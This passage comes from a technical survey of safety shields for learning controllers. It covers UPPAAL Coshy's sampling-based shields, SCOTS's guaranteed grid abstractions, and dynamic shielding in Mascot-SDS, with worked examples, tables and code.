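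Storm is open source, but UPPAAL is free only for non-commercial work by researchers and students at institutions that award academic degrees. Companies, national research agencies, private individuals and academics working under contract to an outside organization need a commercial license. Academic users must register for a key, and the program needs an internet connection to fetch the license, which can be awkward on clusters that block outside access.

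## UPPAAL Coshy: shields for hybrid systems by simulation

UPPAAL Stratego's exact method works on clocks and integers. In the cruise-control example, the user had to replace the real distance between the cars with an integer and leave a margin for the difference. UPPAAL Coshy, which Brorholt and colleagues presented in August 2025, accepts a system's differential equations directly. It divides the state space into a grid of cells, runs UPPAAL's simulator from a few points in each cell to estimate where every action leads, and solves a safety game on the cells. Because simulation can miss possible outcomes, this method gives statistical evidence that the shield is safe but doesn't prove it.

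### The bouncing ball

The main example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. Its state is its height p and velocity v. In free fall, p changes at rate v, and v changes at rate −9.81. When the ball hits the ground, it bounces back at a random 85% to 97% of its speed.

Every 0.1 seconds, the player either hits the ball or does nothing. A hit only works if the ball is at least 4 meters up. It sends a rising ball back down. For example, a ball rising at 5 meters per second falls at 8.5 to 9 meters per second after the hit. If the ball is falling slowly, a hit speeds it up to 4 meters per second. If the ball reaches the ground with almost no speed left, it enters a location called Stop and the player loses. Each hit carries a penalty of 1, so the player should hit as rarely as possible without ever losing.

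Once the ball has lost so much energy that it no longer rises to 4 meters, no action can prevent it from eventually stopping. The shield therefore has to force a hit while the ball still bounces high enough.

To find these states, a tool has to determine which cells can follow each cell. This problem is undecidable for hybrid systems in general. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues expressed it in 2023 as a formula about polynomials. An algorithm can decide such formulas, but its running time may grow doubly exponentially with their size. Coshy avoids this computation by simulating the system.

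### Building the game from simulations

The user chooses a range and a number of cells for each continuous variable. Coshy places n sample points along each dimension of a cell, so with k variables each cell has nᵏ points. For example, if n = 3 and a cell covers velocities from 2.00 to 2.02, Coshy samples velocities of 2.00, 2.01 and just under 2.02. With height as a second dimension, the cell has nine samples.

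Coshy first decides which cells are safe to be in. It rejects a cell if any sample in it violates the requirement. This could overlook a small unsafe area between the samples, but it is exact for the ball because each cell belongs to only one location.

Coshy then simulates each action from every sample in every cell, stopping when the controller has its next choice. The cell where a simulation ends becomes a possible successor. If outcomes are random, Coshy repeats each simulation m times. The successors it finds replace Post(s, a) in the safety game from the first section, and the same elimination produces the shield.

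The time between choices may vary. In one variant of the example, the player can act at random intervals of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. The simulator also handles calls to C code, which zones cannot represent.

Coshy treats only the state at the next choice as a successor. If a tank overflowed and drained back to an acceptable level between two choices, Coshy would not detect the overflow. A user can prevent this by sending the model to an error location that it never leaves when the tank overflows.

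### How sampling misses a transition

Suppose a robot is between 1 and 2 meters from a wall, in a grid with cells one meter wide. An action triples its distance, so the robot can end up 3 to 6 meters away. With n = 2, the samples are at 1 and just under 2, and they lead to 3 and just under 6. Neither lands in the cell from 4 to 5 meters, so if that cell contains a pit, Coshy will classify the action as safe. With n = 3, the middle sample leads to 4.5 and reveals the pit.

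A mistake like this can spread to other cells. If every other action in the starting cell is unsafe, the cell should have been removed from the winning region, but the missing transition keeps it there. The shield then also allows actions that lead into this cell from elsewhere.

The simulator can also miss a transition because of randomness. With two dimensions, n = 4 and m = 20, Coshy runs 320 simulations for each cell and action. If an outcome has a probability of 1% at every sample, the probability that all 320 miss it is about 4%. For an outcome with a probability of 0.1%, it is about 73%. The 2023 method sampled random quantities systematically or used their worst value, such as the greatest loss of speed in a bounce, but someone had to program this for each model. Brorholt and colleagues left this out of Coshy because detecting the sources of randomness automatically proved difficult.

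The grid has the opposite effect, because it blocks an action for a whole cell even if the action is dangerous only in one corner. It can also join two moves that start from different points of a cell into a path that no real ball could follow. If Coshy's simulations found every transition, these errors would only make the shield too cautious, and a shield that is safe for the cells would also be safe for the real states. On a coarse grid, the errors can leave no safe action at all, a problem Brorholt had already encountered in his 2022 thesis.

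This caution often makes up for missed transitions. An action usually has several successors, and a missed one matters only if the simulations found no other losing successor. But nothing ensures that the two kinds of error cancel out.

### The query and the edge of the grid

The query for the ball's shield is:

```
strategy shield = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop
  { v[-13, 13]:1300, p[0, 11]:550, Ball.location }
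```

The `a` in `acontrol` stands for approximate. The braces describe a grid with 1,300 cells for velocity, 550 for height and one value for each of the ball's two locations, in the air and stopped. Each cell is 0.02 wide in velocity and height, for a total of 1300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells. Half belong to Stop and are unsafe from the start. The other 715,000 need about 12.9 million simulations with two actions, nine samples and m = 1. Coshy computed the shield in 218 seconds.

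The ball can leave this grid. If it falls from 10 meters, it reaches the ground at 14 meters per second, which is faster than the limit of 13. Coshy sends all such cases to a single extra cell with no way back, and the user decides how to treat it:

- By default, Coshy stops with an error.
- The user can declare everything outside the grid safe, which suits the ball because a fast ball has energy to spare.
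- The user can declare everything outside unsafe. The shield then also forbids hits that would make the ball too fast.
- Coshy can decide by testing samples outside the grid. For the ball it tests states such as a stopped ball at a height of 22 meters with a velocity of 26. This state is impossible, but it violates the requirement, so Coshy treats the outside as unsafe.

Coshy does not check a declaration that states outside the grid are safe. In the cruise-control example, such a declaration would be wrong for distances below the grid's lower edge, where the cars collide.

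### Variables left out of the grid

An extra continuous variable with 50 cells would make the ball's grid 50 times larger and, with n = 3, also triple the number of samples per cell. Users therefore have a strong reason to leave variables out of the grid. But the simulator needs a value for every variable, so Coshy sets the omitted ones to their values in the model's initial state.

The ball's query leaves out the cost counter, which has no influence on safety. It also leaves out the clock that measures the time until the next choice and the location of the player's automaton, because whenever the player chooses, the clock is 0 and the automaton is in the same location. Every simulation starts correctly as long as the initial state has the right values for both.

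According to UPPAAL's documentation, leaving other state variables out of the grid may produce an invalid strategy. Suppose the player's paddle overheats after several quick hits and then fails for a few seconds. If the grid omits the temperature, every simulation starts with a cold paddle, so the next hit always works in simulation. The shield may then let the ball sink to the last bounce from which a hit can save it, and the paddle may be too hot by then. More samples would not help, because they would all start with the same wrong temperature.

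Simulating complete games under the finished shield can reveal the mistake, because the temperature then changes as the model prescribes.

### Learning under the shield

Brorholt and colleagues first let UPPAAL minimize the number of hits without a shield. The result was a player that never hits the ball, and all 10,000 simulated games ended in Stop. Under the shield, a player that picks at random among the allowed actions keeps the ball in the air, but it hits more often than necessary. The next queries train a better player and test it:

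```
strategy shielded_efficient = minE(c) [<=120]
  {} -> {v, p} : <> time>=120 under compact_shield
E[<=120;100] (max: c) under shielded_efficient
Pr[<=120;10000] (<> Ball.Stop) under shielded_efficient
```

With `{} -> {v, p}`, the learning algorithm bases its decisions on velocity and height alone. `compact_shield` is a compressed version of the shield that allows the same actions. The trained player needs an average of 34.6 ± 0.6 hits in 120 seconds. None of the 10,000 games in the last query ended in Stop.

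### What 10,000 safe runs show

If a run is unsafe with probability q, then N independent runs are all safe with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. A large q would make 10,000 safe runs in a row very unlikely, so the result gives an upper limit for q. UPPAAL calculates such limits with the Clopper–Pearson method, according to its changelog. A 99% confidence interval leaves 0.5% for errors on each side, so the upper limit is the q that solves:

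(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.005

q = 1 − 0.005^(1/10000) ≈ 0.00053

UPPAAL reports a 99% confidence interval from 0 to 0.00053 for the probability that a run is unsafe, which means that at least 99.947% of runs are safe at that confidence level. The caption of the paper's results table gives 99.47%, apparently because a digit was lost.

If all N runs are safe, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 5.3/N. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails therefore takes about 5.3 million runs without a failure.

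Each of these runs lasts 120 seconds and contains about 1,200 decisions. If the risk were 0.00053 in every two minutes, it would be about 1.6% over an hour. The true risk may be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 runs cannot show this.

The result also depends on the player. A trained player may rarely approach the states where the shield has to intervene, so errors in the shield can go unnoticed. A different player, or the same one early in training, could encounter them. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested their shields for a million episodes with a player that acts at random. By the same formula, a million safe episodes imply that at least 99.9995% of the random player's episodes are safe. Even this test covers only the states that the player reached.

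### Sampling against guaranteed reachability

The 2023 paper introduced the method that Coshy automates. Brorholt and colleagues compare their sampling to the "barbaric method", a term credited to the computer scientist Oded Maler.

They also computed the ball's shield with JuliaReach, a program that calculates a set guaranteed to contain every possible successor, the approach that SCOTS takes too. The table shows some of their results:

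| Cell width | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, n = 2 | 2 minutes | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling, n = 4 | 2 minutes | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Sampling, n = 4 | 19 minutes | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24.5 hours | initial state marked unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 hours | safe by construction |

The first row shows that missed transitions can cause real failures. Here, two more samples per dimension were enough to remove them and added 24 seconds of computing. JuliaReach is slow because it needs a separate calculation for each of 3.6 million cells and each action, and it divides every 0.1-second period into 100 steps. The ball is an easy case for JuliaReach because its equations are linear between bounces. Still, the calculation runs only once, and 41 hours is a reasonable time to spend on a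 proof for a product that could injure people.

In another experiment, Brorholt and colleagues checked the sampled transitions against 100 million random moves of the ball. With n = 3 and cells no wider than 1, the sampled transitions covered more than 99% of these moves. This suggests that sampling captures typical moves well, but a single missing transition can make a shield fail.

A shield can also pass a test without failures when the sampling has missed transitions. For a voltage converter with a coarse grid, n = 2 produced a shield that passed the test with the random player. With n = 3, the sampling found more transitions, and the initial state no longer had any safe action. The first shield therefore existed only because the sampling had missed these transitions, though they may come from the coarse grid and never combine into a real failure.

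### Shielding before or after learning

The 2023 experiments also compared training under the shield with adding it after training. They covered five models, including the ball and the cruise control, with ten repetitions for each setting. Agents trained without a shield received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation. Higher penalties improved safety, but none of the penalties guaranteed it. With a penalty of 1,000, a near-optimal agent hit the ball about 48 times in 120 seconds and was still not safe.

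Training under the shield worked better than adding it afterwards because an agent trained without one may learn a plan that depends on entering unsafe states. A shield added later keeps interrupting this plan without offering a better one. In the extreme case of the player that never hits the ball, the shield would have to supply every hit, and it would intervene only when doing nothing has become unsafe, which may not be the moment that minimizes cost.

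Brorholt and colleagues also compared rules for choosing a replacement when the shield allows several actions. For the cruise control, where a lower cost means that the car follows more closely, the results were:

| When the shield was added and how it chose replacements | Cost | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|
| After learning, at random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| After learning, to minimize interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
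| After learning, to minimize cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| After learning, by the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Before learning | 6,912 | – |

Choosing replacement actions to minimize cost reduced it by about 5%, while training under the shield reduced it by 39%. The experiments used only UPPAAL's own learning algorithm, so the gain may differ for neural networks. Adding a shield after training is still useful when the agent can't be retrained, for example because another company supplied it.

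### Compressing the shield into a decision tree

A table with 1,430,000 entries is too large for many of the small processors that control machines. Most neighboring cells allow the same actions, so a few large rectangles can replace those cells. Coshy's CAAP algorithm finds these rectangles, called regions, and stores them as a decision tree. Each branching point in the tree compares one variable with a number, such as v < 3.2, and each endpoint holds a set of allowed actions. To look up a state, the controller follows the comparisons from the top of the tree to an endpoint.

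CAAP starts with one cell and tries to extend it by one step in a randomly chosen dimension. It accepts the extension if the larger region satisfies three rules:

1. All cells in the region allow the same actions.
2. The region does not overlap any region that CAAP has already finished.
3. The region does not cut an original region into pieces that no longer form a single rectangle.

When no dimension allows a further step, the region is finished and CAAP starts the next one.

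The third rule ensures that merging never increases the number of regions. For example, a growing region may meet a neighbor that is five cells high. If it takes the bottom two cells, the other three still form one rectangle, but if it takes only the middle cell, the neighbor is split into two regions. In that case, CAAP tries to extend the growing region to the far edge of the neighbor, and stops expanding in that dimension if this fails. On a fresh grid, every original region is a single cell and cannot be split. The rule matters when CAAP runs again on its own output. This rerun can shrink the tree a little more.

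The table gives the results for four models. In the random walk, the agent must reach a goal before time runs out, choosing between slow moves with a small penalty and fast moves with a large one.

| Model | Cells | Regions | Time to compute shield | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
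| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Compression does not change which actions the shield allows in any state, so the compressed shield is as safe as the original. CAAP does not always find the smallest set of regions, and building a tree from the regions splits some of them again. CAAP is also a separate program, so the user saves the shield to a file, runs CAAP on it, and loads the result back into UPPAAL.

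### Replacing height with energy

Compression makes the finished shield smaller, but Coshy still has to compute the full grid first. A better choice of coordinates can avoid most of that work. When the axes are velocity and height, a falling ball follows a curve that cuts diagonally across the cells, so every cell leads to several others and Coshy needs very small cells to separate safe states from unsafe ones.

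The ball's mechanical energy is easier to follow. For each kilogram of mass, it is:

E = 9.81 · p + v² / 2

The ball's energy changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it. On a grid of energy and velocity, a ball in free fall therefore moves along a single row of cells. With 25 cells for energy, 26 for velocity and the two locations, the grid has only 1,300 cells. Coshy computed this shield in 5 seconds, and CAAP reduced it to 79 regions.

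Energy alone would not show whether the ball is within reach. At E = 50, a ball at the top of its flight is 5.1 meters up and within reach, while a ball falling at 8 meters per second is only 1.8 meters up. Energy and velocity together determine the height. A grid over energy and height does not work, because a rising ball and a falling ball can have the same values of both. Every cell of that grid turned out to be unsafe.

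To use the new coordinates in Coshy, the user adds two functions to the model. One converts energy back to height just after the player chooses, so the simulation can run in the original coordinates, and the other converts height to energy just before the next choice. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) proves that changing coordinates preserves safety if the transitions between cells are exact. If the transitions are sampled, the shield still needs statistical testing.

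For a satellite that has to avoid obstacles while circling a center, replacing the usual x and y coordinates with an angle and a distance reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computing time from 161 seconds to 10. The new shield was also more precise, because the old grid had marked many safe cells around the central obstacle as unsafe.

Both transformations rely on a known quantity that stays constant, which many systems lack. For a cart that balances a pole, Brorholt and colleagues had to find useful coordinates by experiment. They ran the elimination for only three rounds on a coarse grid, which gave a rough outline of the states where the shield would have to intervene. They then fitted a curve through the middle of this outline and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to the curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400, a much smaller reduction than for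 the ball.

The agents performed no worse with the coarser grids. With the shield computed in the new coordinates, a player trained on the ball's original coordinates needed 36.6 hits on average, compared with 37.6 under the original shield. Training the player on energy and velocity as well raised the average to 39.1 hits, so the new coordinates helped in computing the shield but not in learning.

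## SCOTS: guaranteed grid abstractions and the shields built from them

UPPAAL Coshy can miss a transition because it simulates only a few points in each cell. SCOTS also solves a safety game on a grid, but for every cell and action it calculates a box containing every state the system could reach, even under the worst disturbance. Barring numerical errors and mistakes in the user's program, it therefore misses no transitions, and the resulting controller is provably safe. But the user has to do more mathematics beforehand, and the controller is more cautious.

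### What the user writes

SCOTS is a C++ library, so its input is a short program. In the user manual, *SCOTS (0.2)*, Rungger (2017) describes the functions used below.

Suppose an agent controls the heater of a small incubator. The state x is the temperature above that of the room, in tens of degrees, and time is in minutes. The incubator loses heat in proportion to x, and the heater setting u warms it:

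dx/dt = −x + u

The heater has the settings 0, 1 and 2. Drafts can change the rate by up to 0.05 in either direction. The agent picks a setting every half minute, and the heater keeps it until the next choice. The temperature must stay between 0.5 and 1.5. The core of the program is:

```cpp
using state_type = std::array<double,1>;
using input_type = std::array<double,1>;
const double k = std::exp(-0.5);   // sampling time 0.5

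auto post = [&](state_type& x, const input_type& u) {
  x[0] = k*x[0] + (1-k)*u[0];
};
auto radius = [&](state_type& r, const state_type&, const input_type&) {
  r[0] = k*r[0] + (1-k)*0.05;
};

state_type lb{{0}}, ub{{2}}, eta{{0.2}};
input_type ilb{{0}}, iub{{2}}, ieta{{1}};
scots::UniformGrid cells(1, lb, ub, eta), inputs(1, ilb, iub, ieta);

scots::TransitionFunction tf;
scots::Abstraction<state_type,input_type> abs(cells, inputs);
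abs.compute_gb(tf, post, radius);

auto safe = [&](const scots::abs_type& i) {
  state_type c;
  cells.itox(i, c);
  return c[0] > 0.5 && c[0] < 1.5;
};
auto win = scots::solve_invariance_game(tf, safe);
```

`post` calculates where the system is after half a minute without disturbances. This equation has an exact solution, but for most equations `post` has to call a numerical solver, such as the one that comes with SCOTS. `radius` is the growth bound, derived in the next part. The two grids define cells 0.2 wide and the three heater settings. `safe` takes the number of a cell and uses the cell's center to decide whether the cell belongs to the safe set. Testing the center is enough here because the limits 0.5 and 1.5 coincide with cell edges. With other limits, the function would have to check that the whole cell is safe.

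### The growth bound

SCOTS computes one trajectory exactly, starting at the center of the cell with no disturbance. It then needs a bound on how far any other trajectory from the same cell can be from this one after the sampling time.

Let r be the distance between the two trajectories. If the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to x is never more than L, the dynamics change r at a rate of at most L · r. A disturbance of size w adds at most w to this rate. In the worst case, therefore,

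dr/dt = L · r + w

and solving this from the half-width r₀ of the cell gives the growth bound for a sampling time τ:

r(τ) = e^(Lτ) · r₀ + w · (e^(Lτ) − 1) / L

For the incubator, L is −1, w is 0.05 and τ is 0.5. Take the cell centered at 1.2, which covers 1.1 to 1.3, with the heater off. Its center moves to 1.2 · 0.607 = 0.728. The half-width shrinks from 0.1 to

0.607 · 0.1 + 0.05 · 0.393 = 0.080

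Every trajectory from the cell therefore ends in the interval [0.648, 0.808]. This interval overlaps the cells from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.9, so SCOTS records both as successors.

The half-width shrank because different starting temperatures in the incubator converge over time. If the equation were dx/dt = x, L would be +1 and the half-width would grow to 0.197. The interval would be [1.781, 2.176], which touches three cells.

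With several variables, L becomes a matrix. Its diagonal entries bound the effect of each variable on itself and may be negative. The other entries bound the absolute value of one variable's effect on another, because an error in one can shift the other in either direction. For a car driving at speed v, a heading error shifts the position at a rate of at most |v| times that error. With cells 0.2 wide in position and heading, a speed of 1 and a sampling time of 0.3, the half-width in position grows from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.13.

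That figure is too high for most headings. When a car drives along the x-axis, a small heading error hardly affects its x-coordinate, but a single bound for all headings has to cover the worst one. The program may calculate a separate bound for each cell, which reduces the overestimate. The result is still a box with sides parallel to the axes, usually with corners that the car cannot reach. The successors in those corners make the shield more restrictive but not unsafe.

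The bound L must also hold everywhere the system could go during the sampling time, which may include states outside the grid. In Rungger's example of a landing aircraft, the grid covers flight-path angles from −3° to 0°, but within a quarter of a second the angle can be anywhere from −4.29° to 1.22°. A separate program, vnode-lp, can reliably calculate such ranges.

SCOTS accounts for sensor errors by widening the cell before the calculation and the resulting box after it. If the incubator's thermometer can be wrong by 0.01, the interval becomes [0.631, 0.824], which still touches the same two cells. If a box extends beyond the grid, SCOTS treats the action as unavailable in that cell, whereas Coshy lets the user decide how to treat it.

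The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program uses an ordinary numerical solver and rounds its results. Rungger warns that the computed transitions can therefore be wrong. He ran the aircraft example with five combinations of solver and precision, and all five produced the same 5.86 billion transitions. The runs took between 233 and 1,036 seconds. The matching results are good evidence that rounding caused no wrong transitions in this model. A user who needs a strict proof could add a small margin to the growth bound.

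### Why safety on the grid carries over to the real system

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, introduced the theory behind SCOTS. A feedback refinement relation links each real state to the cells that contain it and requires two things:

1. Every action available in a cell is also available in every real state in that cell.
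2. If an action can take the real system from one of these states to a new state, every cell that contains the new state is among the successors of the first cell.

The growth bound ensures the second condition. Suppose the real state is in a winning cell and the agent takes an action that the shield allows. All successors of the cell under this action are winning cells, and the new real state is in one of them. The same argument applies to every later step, so the system is in the safe set at every sampling instant.

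The argument does not depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions. A neural network may use the exact state, camera images or its memory of earlier steps. However, the agent must choose an action on the input grid and hold it for the whole sampling time. If a network outputs a heater setting that is not on the grid, such as 0.4, SCOTS has not checked that setting, and a wrapper has to replace it with an allowed one.

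Older methods related the grid to the real system more loosely. Reissig and colleagues describe two practical problems with this: the controller needed the exact state, and it had to contain the abstraction, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions. With a feedback refinement relation, the controller needs only the current cell and a table. Reissig and colleagues also prove that such a relation must exist if controllers for the grid are always to work in this simple way.

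For shielding, this makes the translation function easy to write when the agent observes the state variables, since it only has to find the cell that contains the current state, and SCOTS provides the function `xtoi` for this. An agent that sees only images still needs a state estimate whose error stays within the measurement bound.

### A shield in all but name

The incubator's safe set has five cells. The table shows the successors for each setting, with cells named by their centers. "Unsafe" means at least one successor lies outside the safe set.

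| Cell | Setting 0 | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Allowed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | unsafe | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.2 | 1, 2 |
| 0.8 | unsafe | 0.8, 1.0 | 1.2, 1.4 | 1, 2 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.2 | unsafe | 0, 1 |
| 1.4 | 0.8, 1.0 | 1.2, 1.4 | unsafe | 0, 1 |

Setting 1 is safe everywhere, so the elimination removes no cell. The last column is the output of `solve_invariance_game`, which Rungger and Zamani call an invariance controller. A pre-shield can use it unchanged.

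The controller is the most permissive one for the grid, but not for the real incubator. At a temperature of 0.89, switching the heater off for half a minute would lower the temperature to about 0.54, which is safe. But 0.89 is in the same cell as 0.71, from which the temperature would fall to about 0.43, so the shield forbids setting 0 in both cases. Smaller cells reduce this loss of permissiveness, but the grid then has more cells.

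The 2016 definition of the controller assigns every input to cells outside the winning region. This is harmless in the original theory, because the controller also stops there and guarantees nothing further. But a pre-shield that copied these lists of inputs would allow the agent any action in exactly those states where the grid offers no safe one. A shield should treat these states as uncovered and hand over to an emergency procedure, or the user should make sure that training starts in the winning region. In version 0.2, the lookup function reports that such a state is "out of winning domain", which a wrapper has to handle.

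SCOTS can also compute reachability controllers, which steer the system to a target. Most of its best-known examples are of this kind, but these controllers make poor shields because they block harmless detours. The 2016 version allows only inputs that bring the system at least one step closer to the target in the worst case, and version 0.2 stores only one input per cell. To shield a vehicle from collisions, the user should instead declare all cells without obstacles safe and solve an invariance problem. The manual mislabels the signature of `solve_invariance_game` as `solve_reachability_game`.

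### The 2016 benchmark

Rungger and Zamani tested the first version on a vehicle that has to drive through a maze to a target. The area measures 10 by 10, and the grid has cells 0.2 wide for the position and heading, or about 91,000 cells in total. They compared SCOTS with published times for Pessoa, an older tool, and for an unreleased program from the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich:

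| Program | Transitions | Building the model | Solving the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessoa | 34.0 million | 13,509 s | 535 s |
| SCOTS, obstacles handled in the game | 37.3 million | 100 s | 413 s |
| SCOTS, obstacles removed from the grid first | 19.0 million | 53 s | 210 s |
| Unreleased program | 28.4 million | 2.33 s | 0.22 s |

The unreleased program built a model of similar size 43 times as fast as SCOTS. The programs ran on different processors, with Pessoa on the oldest, but that cannot explain this difference. Rungger and Zamani attributed it mainly to BDDs, in which adding, reading and removing entries takes a lot of time. The unreleased program also solved the game with a better algorithm, which works backward from the target and avoids repeated passes over the whole grid.

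These times are now mostly of historical interest because version 0.2 adopted a similar backward algorithm and made sparse storage the default. Users can still choose BDDs to save memory or write their own game solvers. For invariance, version 0.2 uses the linear-time elimination from the first section, which starts from the unsafe states.

Memory remains a limit. The aircraft example has three variables, about 8 million cells and 20 inputs, and needs a computer with 32 GB of memory.

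### Getting the controller out

A further line in the program saves the result:

```cpp
write_to_file(scots::StaticController(cells, inputs, std::move(win)), "controller");
```

This creates the file `controller.scs`. Another C++ program can load it and call `get_control(x)`, which returns all allowed inputs for the state x. The MATLAB interface offers the same lookup:

```matlab
con = StaticController('controller');
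u = con.control(x);
Y = con.domain;
```

The last line returns the centers of all winning cells, which is useful for plotting the region the shield covers. In simulation, the aircraft example applies the first input in the list, but a shield has to pass the entire list to the agent.

SCOTS has no counterpart to tempestpy's wrappers, so someone who trains an agent in Python has to call the C++ code from Python or copy the table into a Python program. TUM's *SENSE*, a related tool for systems that communicate over a network, includes a program called bdd2implement that turns controllers stored as BDDs into C++ code or hardware descriptions. This could help put a finished shield on a small robot.

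SCOTS has a permissive open-source license, but the software is dated. The manual for version 0.2 is from March 2017, and the Technical University of Munich now keeps the project page in its web archive. On that page, Rungger and Zamani call SCOTS a baseline implementation for researchers to use and extend. To save BDDs, users must manually correct several lines in CUDD, the library that manages them.

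A fork of Rungger and Zamani's code by Mahmoud Khaled is easier to install because it comes with CUDD already configured and instructions for running everything in Docker. Its troubleshooting guide suggests starting with a growth bound of zero to see whether a problem has any solution, and deriving the correct bound later. This is sensible for a first test but dangerous if the user forgets to replace the zero bound. With a radius of zero, the incubator cell at 1.2 leads only to the point 0.728, so SCOTS would record the cell from 0.7 to 0.9 and miss the one below it, just as sampling one point per cell can miss reachable cells.

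### From SCOTS to Mascot-SDS

Other researchers have built on the SCOTS code. MASCOT, from 2019, extended SCOTS with several grids of different cell sizes, and explores the finer ones only where it needs them. Its successor, Mascot-SDS, adds support for stochastic dynamical systems, in which disturbances are random but bounded. Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues introduced Mascot-SDS in *A Flexible Toolchain for Symbolic Rabin Games under Fair and Stochastic Uncertainties*, where they note that several of its classes keep their SCOTS names. The code repository, MPI-SWS's *MASCOT-SDS*, also includes the SCOTS manual.

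Mascot-SDS replaces the growth bound with a decomposition function. This works for systems in which, after some rearrangement of the equations, each variable affects each other variable in a consistent direction. The tool bounds all successors of a cell by evaluating the function at two opposite corners. In the incubator, a higher starting temperature always leads to a higher final temperature, so the trajectories from 1.1 and 1.3 enclose all those that start between them. The user writes the decomposition function in a C header file and puts everything else in a configuration file.

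The tool also lets users choose between two BDD libraries, CUDD and the multi-threaded Sylvan. For a robot that serves a table, CUDD took 1 hour and 3 minutes, while Sylvan took 2 minutes and 55 seconds on a computer with 48 cores. Sylvan used about 1.1 GB of memory and CUDD about 0.7 GB. BDDs therefore do not have to be slow if enough processors share the work, although this test measured total time rather than model construction alone.

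### Shields that adapt to new obstacles

A shield from any of the tools described so far applies to one safe set. This is a problem for a robot that discovers obstacles while it drives. Computing a new shield after each discovery takes time, and preparing one for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible because 400 cells that may each contain an obstacle allow 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) solved this within Mascot-SDS in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. Before the robot starts, their program computes one shield per cell, for the case where that cell contains the only obstacle. This requires 400 shields instead of 2⁴⁰⁰. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program combines the corresponding shields in two steps.

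The program first keeps only the actions that all these shields allow, which can leave the robot with no action in some cells. Suppose a robot in cell E has to turn left into F or right into G. If only F contains an obstacle, the shield allows the right turn, and if only G does, it allows the left turn. If both cells contain obstacles, no action remains, so the robot must not enter E. In the second step, the program therefore deletes E and every action that could lead to it, and continues as in an ordinary safety game until nothing changes.

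Corsi and colleagues prove that the resulting shield allows exactly the same actions as one computed from scratch for all the obstacles together. Any action that is safe for all the obstacles together is also safe for each one alone, so the first step never removes an action the final shield should keep. The second step is faster than a fresh computation because the first has already removed many transitions.

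The method relies on each separate shield being most permissive, meaning that it allows every safe action in each cell. If each shield stored only one safe action per cell, two shields might store different actions for the same cell, and combining them would leave no action there even if some action were safe for both.

### Handing over from one shield to the next

The robot sees only a square around itself, and the square moves with it. An obstacle just outside the square could come into view at the next step, when it may be too late to avoid. Corsi and colleagues therefore surround the square with an artificial fence, which they treat as an obstacle. Each shield then keeps the robot inside the area it can currently see, where it knows about every obstacle.

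The fence alone does not guarantee a safe handover. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Corsi and colleagues argued that it did, because the next square reveals that some of the fenced area was free. They corrected this in the revised version with a counterexample. A robot may need almost the whole square to turn around. If it moves one step to the right and a new obstacle comes into view there, the new square may leave too little room for the same maneuver, in which case the new shield allows no action at the robot's position.

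The old shield still works in this situation, because the robot has not left the old square and nothing inside it has changed. The corrected method keeps using the old shield until a new one covers the robot's current position. The robot then always has a safe action if it had one at the start. The proof requires all obstacles to stand still, because the old shield would not account for another robot that drove into the old square.

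### The navigation experiments

The simulated robot has a position (x, y) and a heading θ, and it chooses its speed v and turning rate a every 0.1 seconds:

x′ = x + 0.1 · v · cos θ + w₁

y′ = y + 0.1 · v · sin θ + w₂

θ′ = θ + 0.1 · a + w₃

The robot has five speeds from −0.4 to 0.4 and 17 turning rates from −4 to 4, which gives 85 actions. The disturbances w₁ and w₂ can shift it by 0.01 per step, and w₃ can turn it by 0.02 radians. A robot that stops right beside an obstacle may therefore drift into it, so stopping is not always safe. The visible square reaches from −1 to 1 in both directions, and the fence around it is 0.3 thick.

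Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes on a personal computer:

| Cell width in position | Cell width in heading | Building the model | Computing the shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Corsi and colleagues then tested the shields on 70 randomly generated tasks in which the robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything. A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposed actions using the whole map. The shield, which had information only about the square, replaced each unsafe action with the closest allowed one. The robot never violated the safety requirement. Combining prepared shields was almost always faster than computing new ones, and the advantage grew with finer grids, up to a factor of five.

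The program was still slow compared with the robot. The average time per step ranged from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, while the model assumes a new action every 0.1 seconds. On a real robot, the old shield could in principle stay in use while the program prepares the next one, since its guarantee holds as long as obstacles stand still. The robot would then have to stay within the old square for longer, and the experiments did not test this.

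The robot also sometimes got stuck. The requirement covers only safety, so a robot that goes back and forth behind an obstacle forever satisfies it. Choosing the closest allowed action does not prevent this, because the choice depends only on the current step and not on whether the replacement lets the robot make progress later.

The experiments tested a post-shield on an agent that had already finished learning, so they did not measure whether an agent learns faster or better under the shield. Because the shields change from step to step, an agent that trains with them might find it harder to predict which actions will be available.

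### Were these the first shields from abstraction-based control?

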